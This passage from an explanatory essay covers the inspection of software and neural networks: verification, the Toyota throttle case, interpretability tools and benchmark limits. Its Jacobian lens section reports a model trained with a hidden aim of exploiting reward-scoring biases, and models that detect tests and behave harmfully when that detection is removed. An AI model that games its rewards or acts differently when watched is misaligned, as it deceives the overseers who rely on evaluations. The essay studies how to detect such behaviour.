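The formula is only a rough guide to real programs. Branches are often not independent. The throttle program has two branches, but no input can make $x$ at most 1,000 and $3x$ equal to 36,963, so it has three paths, not four. Loops raise the count, since each repetition makes a longer path, and a loop with no fixed limit can produce infinitely many. In *Automatically Computing Path Complexity of Programs*, Bang, Aydin and Bultan therefore calculate an upper bound on the number of paths up to a chosen length, so that a tester can judge beforehand how hard it will be to cover them.

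Even testing every path would not catch every defect. A program that divides 100 by $x - 7$ has a single path, which fails only when $x$ is 7.

In practice, testers run only some of a program's possible paths. NIST, the American standards institute, describes a method in which the tester starts from a baseline path and picks further paths, whose number grows in proportion to the program's complexity. For 100 branches in sequence, the tester can change one decision at a time, which gives 101 tests including the baseline. Those tests will miss a fault that appears only when two decisions both differ from the baseline.

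A tester could also run the software on a random sample of inputs. Symons and Horner reject this because, they argue, statistical inference requires errors to follow the distribution of a random variable, and nothing guarantees that software errors do. This seems to be the weakest step in their argument. If the tester draws inputs at random from those that users supply, each run either fails or succeeds, and the proportion that fail is well defined however many paths the software has. After 3,000 runs without a failure, she can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails, because $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$.

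Such a sample does not locate any faults, though, and it stops being informative if the inputs change. Symons and Horner point out that "soak testing", in which engineers run software for a long time and record failures, describes only the behaviour seen during that time. Volkswagen's software would have passed any number of tests on rollers. Very rare failures are also impractical to rule out by testing, since showing that fewer than one occurs per billion hours would take about three billion hours without a failure.

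### Covering many paths at once

The number of paths matters so much to Symons and Horner because a test checks only one at a time. A proof can cover them all together, as a simple example shows. Suppose that each of 100 branches adds either 0 or 1 to a counter that starts at 0. If the counter is at most $k$ after $k$ branches, it is at most $k+1$ after the next one, so it is at most 100 at the end of all $2^{100}$ paths. This is mathematical induction, which Durán and Formanek mention as one way mathematicians prove things about infinitely many numbers without trying each one. A static analyser that tracks the range of possible values would reach the same answer in 100 steps.

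People have also proved that useful programs meet their specifications. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls memory and decides which programs may run. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do only what the specification allows. A program of that size with one branch every ten lines would have about $10^{262}$ paths.

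The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, compared with about 2.2 to design and write the kernel. Of the 20, about 11 were specific to seL4, and the rest went into tools and libraries that other projects could use. The proof is about 200,000 lines long in the proof assistant Isabelle, or some 23 lines for each line of C. If the seL4-specific work grew only in proportion to the code, proving a program of a million lines would take more than 1,200 person-years, although AI systems that search code for defects and help with proofs may reduce this.

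Klein and colleagues also had to assume that the compiler, the processor and about 600 lines of assembly code worked correctly. Symons and Horner think that assumptions like these undermine proofs in general. They know of no error-free compiler for widely used languages such as C++ and Java. They add that a program that checks other programs must itself be checked by another program, and so on. The one way they see to end this chain is a final checker small enough to test completely, but they estimate that even the part of it that reads the code would have about $10^{45}$ paths.

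That estimate rules out testing every path of the checker, but people could still read its code or prove it correct. Isabelle passes every step of a proof through a fairly small core, so an inspector has to trust much less code than the whole proof assistant contains. In 2013 Sewell, Myreen and Klein also proved that seL4's binary correctly implements its C code, which removed the need to trust the compiler.

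Model checking automates some of this work. A model checker takes a description of a system with a finite number of states and a requirement about how the states may follow one another, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". It either confirms that the system meets the requirement or gives an example that breaks it. The number of states can grow as fast as the number of paths, so Symons and Horner argued in 2016 that model checking avoids the problem only for restricted kinds of program. In 2019 they acknowledged that model checkers had verified hardware circuits with at least $10^{50}$ states. They also mentioned that a model checker had found errors in a control system meant to make buildings more resistant to earthquakes, and that these errors would have made the buildings less resistant.

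In the 2019 paper, Symons and Horner mainly argue that no method can verify all software. Nearly all business and scientific programs do arithmetic, and the axioms of arithmetic have infinitely many models, meaning different mathematical structures in which the axioms are true. Symons and Horner argue that an inspector would have to compare the program with each model in turn, which would take forever. But she doesn't have to check the models one at a time, because a theorem that follows from the axioms holds in all of them. Their conclusion is still correct, because Turing's result implies it. It has little bearing on an inspector with one program to check, for whom the obstacle is more likely to be the work required for the proof.

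### Architecture and technical debt

In *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, Newman answers the path argument differently. He thinks people can understand a program without following every path, provided its builders divided it into parts that a person can survey. If they did not, he considers the resulting opacity contingent, because better engineering would have prevented it.

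He mainly criticizes an account of climate models by Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg. They argue that when a complex climate model fails to match observations, scientists cannot trace the failure to one of its assumptions and have to accept or reject the model as a whole. One reason is "fuzzy modularity", meaning that the model's parts interact so continuously that it is hard to draw clear boundaries between them. Programmers have also added kludges, clumsy fixes that work but that nobody understands well. Some features inherited from earlier models have also become hard to change, which Lenhard and Winsberg call generative entrenchment.

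Newman considers these familiar failures of software engineering. Programmers who take a shortcut to get something working incur technical debt, which later causes errors and extra maintenance for them or their successors. He says many global climate models fail to conserve energy, probably because their builders joined ocean and atmosphere models that used different grids and coastlines. The modellers then adjust the combined model to compensate, which makes its behaviour even harder to understand.

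A good division into modules could greatly reduce the testing a program needs. Suppose a program's 100 branches fall into ten modules with ten branches each. Testing every path of each module separately takes $10 \times 2^{10} = 10{,}240$ runs, compared with $2^{100}$ for the whole program. Symons and Alvarado object in *Can we trust Big Data?* that interactions between the modules introduce new untested paths even when each module is reliable. They are right if one module can change data that another depends on. But if modules affect each other only through a few values with stated limits, an inspector can check each module against those limits and largely ignore what happens inside the others.

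Newman cites a study by Li and colleagues on the trouble that connections between modules can cause. They analyzed the defect records of a large commercial system through six releases over 17 years. Defects that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to fix as defects in a single component, and were six to eight times as likely to survive from one release to the next. About 80 percent of these multi-component defects were concentrated in 20 percent of the components, and the same components tended to cause trouble in release after release. The study covered only one system, and the records cannot show how a better design would have turned out, but an inspector could use them to decide where to look first.

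Another study that Newman discusses fits his view less well. Pipitone and Easterbrook compared three climate models with three open-source projects and found that the climate models scored well on defect density, the number of defects relative to the amount of code. They warned that the teams might record defects differently, and that climate modellers may be used to ignoring certain kinds. They also suggested that the modellers might have more technical debt, a point Newman emphasizes. The study mainly weakens Newman's charge that climate modellers are poor engineers. It provides little evidence about whether architecture affects opacity, because code with few recorded defects can still be hard to follow.

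Alexander and Easterbrook drew top-level diagrams of eight climate models by extracting the structure from the models' code. Newman takes this as evidence of bad practice, because the developers should already have had such diagrams. The result is also useful to outsiders, because it shows that a tool can replace some of the missing documentation.

Durán and Formanek reply to Newman that good engineering itself makes software opaque, because programmers deliberately hide the details of one part from people working on another. This makes a module opaque to the people who use it, but an inspector with the source code can look inside. Old code is much harder to inspect when the programmers who wrote it have left without explaining it. Symons and Alvarado note that engineers often work around such code because replacing it would cost too much, or because the system, such as flight-control software,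 has to keep running.

### Trust without inspection

Durán and Formanek accept that scientists cannot survey most simulations, but argue that scientists can still be justified in believing the results. Their account, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory of knowledge by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. On this view, a researcher is justified in believing a claim about a simulation's results if her belief comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In Goldman's own example, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next will be good, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine may have been luck. Durán later extended computational reliabilism from simulations to other algorithms.

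Durán and Formanek set out four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. They consider verification and validation the strongest. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real system. A second source is robustness analysis, in which researchers look for results that differently built models share. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one that represented populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. In the second, 5 to 10 percent more of the population was infected, because it left out much of the detail about who meets whom.

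The other sources are the history of successes and failures with similar techniques, and expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek consider expertise rather weak by itself, but say that climate scientists have to rely on it more because they have little data for validation.

Unlike Goldman's theory, Durán and Formanek's account requires that the methods supporting a simulation be shown to be reliable, so a researcher who relies on a verification procedure must be able to give reasons for trusting it. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends or measure how much reliability each source provides.

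Newman had already argued against treating a simulation as an authority in its own right. He says scientists depend on each other's work, but decide how far to trust a colleague by talking to her and seeing how well she can explain what she did. They cannot question a program this way, but they can question its developers, which Durán and Formanek's requirement to give reasons allows.

Alvarado (2020), in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, objects to a looser kind of trust, where people rely on something simply because they have no reason to doubt it, as a driver with a green light trusts that the cars on the other road will stop. Alvarado argues that scientific instruments have never gained their status through this kind of trust. A simulation needs sound theory, properly curated data and empirical evidence for its results, and scientists who trust it without them are too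 much like people who worship an oracle. This objection mostly doesn't apply to computational reliabilism, because its four sources are kinds of evidence, but a given simulation may have very little of that evidence.

Symons and Horner cite a study by Hatton (1997) of about 15 scientific programs, each with at least 50,000 lines, whose results were accurate to one significant digit at most. They also mention nbody6, a widely used program for simulating gravity, which mixes numbers of different precision about 10,000 times in some 30,000 lines. Removing the mixtures changes its results. Long use of a program would not necessarily reveal such problems. Comparing independent programs might reveal them, but agreement between two climate models is weaker evidence that they are correct if both inherited the same code.

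### Toyota's throttle software

Two teams of engineers examined the throttle-control software in Toyota cars after drivers reported unintended acceleration. In 2010, at the request of Congress, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked NASA for help. NASA's team worked for about ten months and reported in early 2011. Its software analysis focused on the 2005 Camry.

Toyota gave the team access to the source code, and they analyzed more than 280,000 lines. They ran three static analyzers (Coverity, CodeSonar and Uno) and used the model checker Spin on parts of the logic. They also built mathematical models of the control algorithms, while other engineers tested vehicles and hardware.

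NASA found no electronic fault that explained the reports of large throttle openings. The engineers said that the system was too complex for them to prove it could not cause unintended acceleration, and that finding no fault did not clear the system. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went further when he announced the results, saying there was no electronic cause.

The second team worked for people who were suing Toyota. Michael Barr, a specialist in software built into devices, led seven engineers who studied the source code in a secure room in Maryland. He produced a report of more than 750 pages in April 2013 and testified that October about a 2007 crash in Oklahoma in which a 2005 Camry sped out of control, injuring the driver and killing her passenger.

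Barr testified that a small corruption of memory could stop one of the tasks, the separate jobs that the processor runs in turn. One task calculated the throttle angle and also performed several safety checks, so if it stopped, the throttle could stay open with some of the protections against this disabled. The watchdog, a timer that should restart the processor when the software stops working, would not reliably detect the problem. The plaintiffs' engineers deliberately stopped tasks in test vehicles and found that the driver could lose control of the throttle.

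Barr's team also had better information about the hardware. NASA's engineers had believed that the main memory could detect and correct flipped bits, but according to Barr it could not. They had also relied on Toyota's estimate that the software used at most 41 percent of its stack, an area of memory for temporary data. Barr calculated 94 percent, which left much less room before the stack could overflow and corrupt other data.

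Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who also testified against Toyota, criticized the program's roughly 10,000 global variables. Many parts of a program can change a global variable, so an inspector cannot safely check one part without considering the others. Newman complains about this sort of architecture, and it makes the path problem about as bad as Symons and Alvarado fear.

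Barr could not prove that a memory error had occurred in the car that crashed, because restarting the engine would have erased the traces. But the jury only had to decide what was more likely than not, and it found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in damages. Toyota disputed the experts' theory and settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. The two teams' findings are compatible, since NASA had never ruled out a software fault and Barr had identified a possible one. His conclusion about the crash is harder to assess, because he was working for one side in a lawsuit and independent engineers cannot repeat his analysis while Toyota's source code remains secret.

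## Tools for inspecting neural networks

Barr's team could link a possible throttle fault to one task in Toyota's software because programmers had written that task to do a particular job. Nobody assigns jobs to a neural network's weights, so an inspector who has every weight must still work out which parts of the network do what. The main tools for this are probes, interventions on activations, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs, all of which need white-box access. An inspector can also test the network's behaviour from outside.

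### Why weights are hard to read

Two networks with very different weights can behave identically. In the "exclusive or" network described earlier, the output is $h_1 - 2h_2$. Multiplying the weights and offset of $h_2$ by ten and changing the −2 to −0.2 leaves every output the same, so a large weight is poor evidence that a connection matters. Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, also leaves the outputs unchanged, and ten units have about 3.6 million possible orders.

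Single units are not much easier to interpret, because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, express as a sum. On this hypothesis a network represents each concept, or feature, as a direction across many units, and it has more features than units. Its activations $\mathbf{x}$ are then

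$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_j a_j\,\mathbf{f}_j,$$

where $\mathbf{f}_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is its strength, which is zero for most features at any moment.

Suppose a layer has two units but three features: French with the direction (1, 0), cooking with (0, 1) and law with (0.6, 0.8). A passage about law, with strength 2, produces the activations (1.2, 1.6). A French recipe with strength 1.2 for French and 1.6 for cooking would produce the same activations. Someone who watched only the first unit would see it respond to both French and law. It is plausible that large models represent features this way, but nobody has a list of a large model's true features to check this against.

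Most of the research concerns language models, which handle text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. At each token, the model keeps a long list of activations called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds its output to it, and a final step turns the list into a score for each token in the vocabulary.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some fact about the input from a network's activations. One of the 113 tasks that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected was to pick out front-page newspaper headlines. To build a probe for this, an inspector gathers headlines with known answers, runs the model on each, and records the activations $\mathbf{x}$ at the last token. She then fits weights $\mathbf{w}$ and an offset $b$ so that

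$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)}}$$

is close to 1 for front-page headlines and close to 0 for the rest. If the probe also works on new headlines, the activations contain information about the answer.

However, the network may not use that information. Suppose a bank's model receives applicants' postcodes, and a probe can recover their ethnicity from its activations. The model may be basing decisions on ethnicity, or the information may have come from the postcodes without affecting any decisions. A probe also measures only the concept the inspector chose, and it requires labelled examples of that concept.

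### Changing the activations

An inspector can test whether a network uses some information by altering its activations partway through a run. Given a direction linked to a concept, she can add a multiple of it to the activations (steering) or remove the part of the activations that lies along it (ablation). If the output changes as expected, that is better evidence that the network uses the information than a probe alone can give.

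She first needs suitable directions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, obtained one for every token in the vocabulary of the Claude models, which the company Anthropic develops. They call their tool the Jacobian lens. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream $h_\ell$ at position $t$ would affect the final layer at that position and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

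$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right].$$

Multiplying an activation vector by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words that the activations tend to make the model produce, now or later. $J_\ell$ is averaged over prompts, which removes effects specific to one prompt.

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. They swapped the Soccer and Rugby components of the activations, leaving everything else unchanged, and the model answered "Rugby". If the Soccer component were 5 and the Rugby component 1, the swap would subtract four times the Soccer direction and add four times the Rugby direction.

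The lens can also show intermediate steps that never appear in the output. When the researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven".

Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for whatever a small number of these directions can express together. The J-space never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in the activations, but it strongly affected what the model reported. They split the activations for various concepts into a part inside the J-space, which held 6 to 7 percent of the variance, and a part outside it. Swapping the inside parts put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the outside parts.

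The lens also picked up misbehaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into models. One model, built by other researchers to test teams of auditors, had a hidden aim of exploiting biases in the software that scored its answers during training. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among its top 25 lens words even when it was asked an ordinary question, such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the aim. But Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to count. An inspector who did not know about the aim would have had to notice those two words in a list made up mostly of words like "chat" and "assistant".

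The lens can identify only concepts that have a single-token name. It may list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. In roughly the first third of the layers, its lists are mostly noise, and some lists from later layers also make no sense. Routine processing also largely bypasses the J-space. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, a model that could not use the J-space still produced fluent text and recalled simple facts. A harmful habit that training had made routine might therefore never appear in the lens, and Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space would catch every dangerous plan.

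### Sparse autoencoders

The activations (1.2, 1.6) in the two-unit example could mean either law or a French recipe. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to describe activations with as few features as possible, and so it favours one of these readings. It needs no labels. Its encoder turns the activations $\mathbf{x}$ into a list of feature strengths $\mathbf{z}$, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

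$$\mathbf{z} = \max(0,\;W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to reduce the average of

$$L = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second term, the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a chosen number $\lambda$, penalizes long descriptions.

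Let the decoder's columns be the directions for French, cookery and law, with no decoder offset, and let $\lambda$ be 0.1. Suppose the encoder is

$$\mathbf{z} = \max\left(0,\;\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\mathbf{x} - \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.5 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix}\right).$$

For the activations (1.2, 1.6), the rows of the matrix give −0.4, 0.4 and 2. Subtracting the offsets leaves −0.9, −0.1 and 1.9, so $\mathbf{z}$ is (0, 0, 1.9), which means law alone. The decoder turns this into 1.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.14, 1.52). The loss is

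$$0.06^2 + 0.08^2 + 0.1 \times 1.9 = 0.01 + 0.19 = 0.20.$$

The strengths for a French recipe, (1.2, 1.6, 0), would rebuild the activations perfectly, but their penalty would be 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28. Training therefore favours the law feature, even if the passage was a French recipe. The preference for few features is an assumption about how networks store information, and the loss does not test it.

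Real autoencoders are much larger. Korznikov and colleagues trained some with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 2,304 activations in its residual stream. To name a feature, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly, or have a language model describe them. Early work found features for DNA sequences and legal terms. Many newer designs replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active features. One of these, TopK, keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each input.

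### How well the features hold up

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues first tested autoencoders on synthetic activations with known features. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were common and others rare, four autoencoder designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK found 43 percent of the features, but the other three found only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9 percent, while a closely related design found 3 of the 3,200. Real features are probably not random directions, so these figures may not apply to language models, but they show that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well from the wrong features even when a correct set exists.

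Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models with part of each autoencoder held at or near random values. In one version, the feature directions had to stay close to where they had started. These constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 for how interpretable their features were, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted changes to the model's behavior. Fully trained features could still be meaningful, since the constrained versions also learned something in the parts that were free to change. But a good score on these tests doesn't prove that an autoencoder's features are real.

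In a more practical test, Kantamneni and colleagues examined whether autoencoder features make better probes than raw activations. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of five ordinary ways to build a probe, then repeated the choice with autoencoder probes included. When data were plentiful, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average results on new data got slightly worse. When data were scarce, or one answer was much more common than the other, including autoencoder probes didn't improve average results. Autoencoder probes also often did worse than ordinary ones when the new data differed from the training data, for example when the researchers changed the language of the sentences.

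This is strong evidence against using autoencoders when an inspector already knows what she wants to detect and has labelled examples, but weaker evidence about their main attraction, finding concepts that nobody has thought to label. Kantamneni and colleagues had some success using them to find mislabelled data and misleading patterns in the tasks, but simpler methods worked about as well.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found one reason why scores can mislead. In many language models a few activations are enormous, and they depend very little on the text. As a result, most of the variance lies along a single direction, and an autoencoder that reproduces this direction scores well however badly it does on the rest. If $w$ is that direction's share of the variance, and the autoencoder reproduces it almost perfectly, the unexplained share $U$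 is

$$U_{\text{total}} \approx (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}.$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, $w$ is about 99.89 percent. The autoencoders did not explain 33 percent of the remaining 0.11 percent, but this is 0.04 percent of the total variance, so they appeared to explain 99.96 percent.

The same direction also undermined a common way of finding important features, which is to delete each one and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders several times from different random starting points. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 features ranked most important had no counterpart in another run, compared with an expected 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random. An inspector who relied on this method would therefore have mostly studied features that arose by chance in training. This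 happens because many different sets of features can add up to one large component, as long as their other parts cancel out. Deleting one feature upsets the cancellation and damages the output, which makes the feature look important.

They fixed much of this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterward, which raised the share of top-50 features that recurred from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. In GPT-2, an old and small OpenAI model, restoring the penalty on feature strengths also worked. As in the law example, one feature that points the right way incurs a smaller penalty than several that don't. However, even with the dominant direction removed, only 44 to 68 percent of all features recurred, and much of the other variance remained unexplained.

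### Attribution graphs

An autoencoder lists the features active at one point in a network. To follow how some features produce others, researchers often use a transcoder, which has a similar structure. A language model's layers include a block that transforms the activations at each token separately. An autoencoder rebuilds the block's output from that same output, whereas a transcoder predicts it from the block's input, so the transcoder's features describe what the block does. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares the two at six places in an image generator, where the transcoders performed as well as the autoencoders or slightly better with the same number of active features.

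With transcoders in several layers, a program can draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the scores for possible outputs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the strength of the link from a source $s$ to a target $t$ as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of its effect on the target. A source with activity 1.9 contributes 0.95 through a weight of 0.5, but only 0.019 through a weight of 0.01. The program drops links below a chosen threshold, and human experts then work out the final circuit from those that remain. They have to do much of this by hand, although *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes an automatic way of grouping related features.

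A graph explains one output for one prompt, and the model may take a different route for another prompt. The graph also describes a simplified copy of the network, in which transcoder or autoencoder features replace parts of the original. If those features are unreliable, the graph will be too. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the copy keeps it fixed. If a model answers a question by looking up a name earlier in the text, the graph can therefore show how the name led to the answer, but not why attention selected that name.

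### Toolkits and released features

Until others released trained autoencoders, anyone inspecting a model's features had to train their own for each layer they wanted to study, which took skill, computing and access to the model. Now they can download collections such as Gemma Scope, for Google's Gemma models, and Llama Scope, for Meta's Llama models. Kantamneni and colleagues took all their autoencoders from these two collections, including some with about a million features. The website Neuronpedia displays features from such collections with descriptions, so people can browse them without running the model.

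Open-source programs have also made attribution graphs easier to produce. Circuit-tracer is the reference program for computing them, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for working with these graphs and with cross-layer transcoders, which predict the outputs of several layers. Neuronpedia has Jacobian lens results from open models, and *J-Space*, an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

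Outsiders can also use the released collections to check the tools. Delisle and Tan found that Gemma Scope 2's autoencoders missed about 2.1 times as much of the variance outside the dominant direction as their overall scores suggested. The developers of some other collections had rescaled the activations before training and largely avoided the problem. All this work requires public model weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude without Anthropic's help.

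### Behavioural tests that run out

An inspector with only black-box access can still give a model tasks and score the results. These tests measure what a model does, which may be all a buyer needs, but they can stop working when models improve.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task at which a model fails half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate requires some tasks that are too hard for the model. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable because its collection has too few long tasks. It reported a result of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Two models above that level could differ greatly without METR being able to tell.

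A model can fail a benchmark problem because the test is flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, with automatic tests that check each solution. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, which Epoch AI, a research institute, covers in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). At least 59.4 percent of the 138, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, no model could legitimately score above about 84 percent. The audit chose problems that models often failed, so the rate of flaws in the other 362 is probably lower. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

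Newer tests can quickly become too easy for AI models. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5 percent. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September with the standard software for connecting models to the puzzles, and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working text. An inspector who saw only one of these scores would misjudge either the model's progress or how much help it had needed from the software.

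A model may also behave differently because it detects a test, as Volkswagen's engine software did. White-box tools can help reveal this. In some safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the output of the Jacobian lens, which suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test. When they removed the corresponding components from the activations, the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour that the ordinary test had missed.

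### Faults in the tools and properties of the network

Some of these failures clearly come from the tools. Delisle and Tan repaired one without changing the language model, and Gurnee and colleagues have begun to extend their lens to phrases. METR could add longer tasks. The reason so many autoencoder features fail to recur is less clear. The tool could be missing a true list of features, as it did with Korznikov's synthetic data, or the network might have no single list to find. Work by Gerasimov and colleagues, which Delisle and Tan cite, points toward the second possibility. Gerasimov's team found that individual features often differ between runs, while the larger spaces that the features cover together mostly stay the same. Similarly, two surveyors could both map a field correctly with their axes at different angles.

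Søgaard examines five properties of deep networks as possible sources of their opacity. The networks are large, use continuous numbers, and are nonlinear. He also calls them instrumental, because their internal parameters have no meaning assigned in advance, and incremental, because they learn from small batches of data in a particular order. To test each property, he imagines adding it to a small model that people already understand, such as a short chain of yes-or-no questions. He concludes that size is enough to prevent experts from explaining a network's outputs by inspection. He also concludes that incremental training is enough to prevent them from explaining how the data produced the network's weights, unless the training method guarantees the same result whatever the order of the data. In his analysis, none of the other three properties causes either problem by itself.

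Size seems to matter less when a model has the right structure. In a balanced tree of yes-or-no questions with a million possible endings, reaching any one ending takes only about 20 questions, since $2^{20}$ is just over a million. A program can print those 20 for any decision. Søgaard would still call the tree opaque, because nobody could explain it in general, but a loan applicant could use the printout to see why the bank refused her. In a typical neural network, nearly every unit can affect every output, so there is no such short list of steps to print. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are attempts to produce one. Their designers also face a trade-off that Søgaard describes, in which a smaller summary of a network is easier to understand but less faithful to it. The number $\lambda$ in the autoencoder's loss sets that balance.

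When a network is trained incrementally, its final weights can depend on the order of the training examples. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and each example moves it halfway toward a target. Targets of 1 and then 3 move it to 0.5 and then 1.75, but in the opposite order it ends at 1.25. The final weight alone does not reveal the order, so even with better tools for reading weights, an inspector would need records of the training.

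Boge makes a related distinction between two dimensions of opacity, how a network learns and what it has learned, and argues that researchers can reduce one without reducing the other. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, for instance, tracked how information flowed through the layers of networks during training, and their analysis did not depend on what the data was about. The physicists who erased particle masses from a network's data found out what the network relied on without needing to know how it had learned to do so. Probes, autoencoders and the Jacobian lens mainly address what a network has learned, so even perfect versions of them would leave much of how it learns unexplained.

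Boge also thinks it is hard to find out what a network has learned when the answer is new to science. The physicists already had the concept of mass, and Gurnee and colleagues already knew about the hidden aim. In a search for unknown particles, a network trained without labels might group collisions by a property that no theory mentions. An autoencoder might isolate the feature and collect examples of it, but scientists would still have to work out what the examples had in common. Boge compares this to Faraday's idea of magnetic lines of force, which took about two decades to develop fully.

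## What inspection costs in computing

Anyone who wants to use probes, autoencoders or attribution graphs first has to run the model. Running the largest models takes hardware that few inspectors own, even when the developer has published the weights. Some analyses need much more computing than an ordinary run, and working out what a particular training document contributed to the model is one of the most demanding.

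### Holding the weights

The French company Mistral AI put the weights of its model Mistral Large 4 on Hugging Face on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Anyone can download them, but there are about a trillion. If the exact number is 1.05 trillion and each weight takes two bytes, a common format, the weights occupy

$$1.05\times10^{12}\times 2 = 2.1\times10^{12}\ \text{bytes},$$

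or 2.1 terabytes. Neural networks usually run on accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once, most of which are graphics processing units (GPUs). A common kind has 80 gigabytes of memory. An inspector would need 27 of them just to hold the weights, before storing any activations.

Mistral also offers a version with about four bits for each weight. At exactly half a byte each, the weights would take 525 gigabytes. Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, puts the actual file at about 610 gigabytes, probably because such formats add scaling factors and keep some parts of the model at higher precision. Eight 80-gigabyte accelerators could hold it, leaving 30 gigabytes free. Mistral recommends four of NVIDIA's B200 or B300 chips, which have more memory each. Compression made a similar difference for the previous model, Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion weights. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*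 says the two-byte version needs several connected machines, while the compressed versions run on one.

Mistral Large 4 uses only about 52 billion of its weights for each token. It selects four of its 128 specialized subnetworks each time, plus one that it always uses. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may need different subnetworks.

An inspector with a single accelerator could keep the weights on a disk and load each part when the model needs it. The 52 billion active weights take up 104 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a disk that reads five gigabytes a second would need about 21 seconds to load them for each token. A reply of 1,000 tokens would take nearly six hours. She could ask the model a few questions this way, but not the thousands that a benchmark requires. Processing an existing text is faster than generating a new one, because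 the model can process all the existing tokens together. One pass through the full 2.1 terabytes of weights takes about seven minutes.

### Storing activations and training autoencoders

Activations can take up more space than the weights. If a layer has 8,192 activations for each token, and an inspector stores them for a billion tokens at two bytes each, she needs

$$8{,}192\times10^{9}\times2\approx1.6\times10^{13}\ \text{bytes},$$

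or about 16 terabytes for that layer. Sixty such layers would take almost a petabyte, which is 1,000 terabytes. A probe needs far less. With 5,000 labelled examples and one token from each, the activations come to about 82 megabytes, which fits on any laptop.

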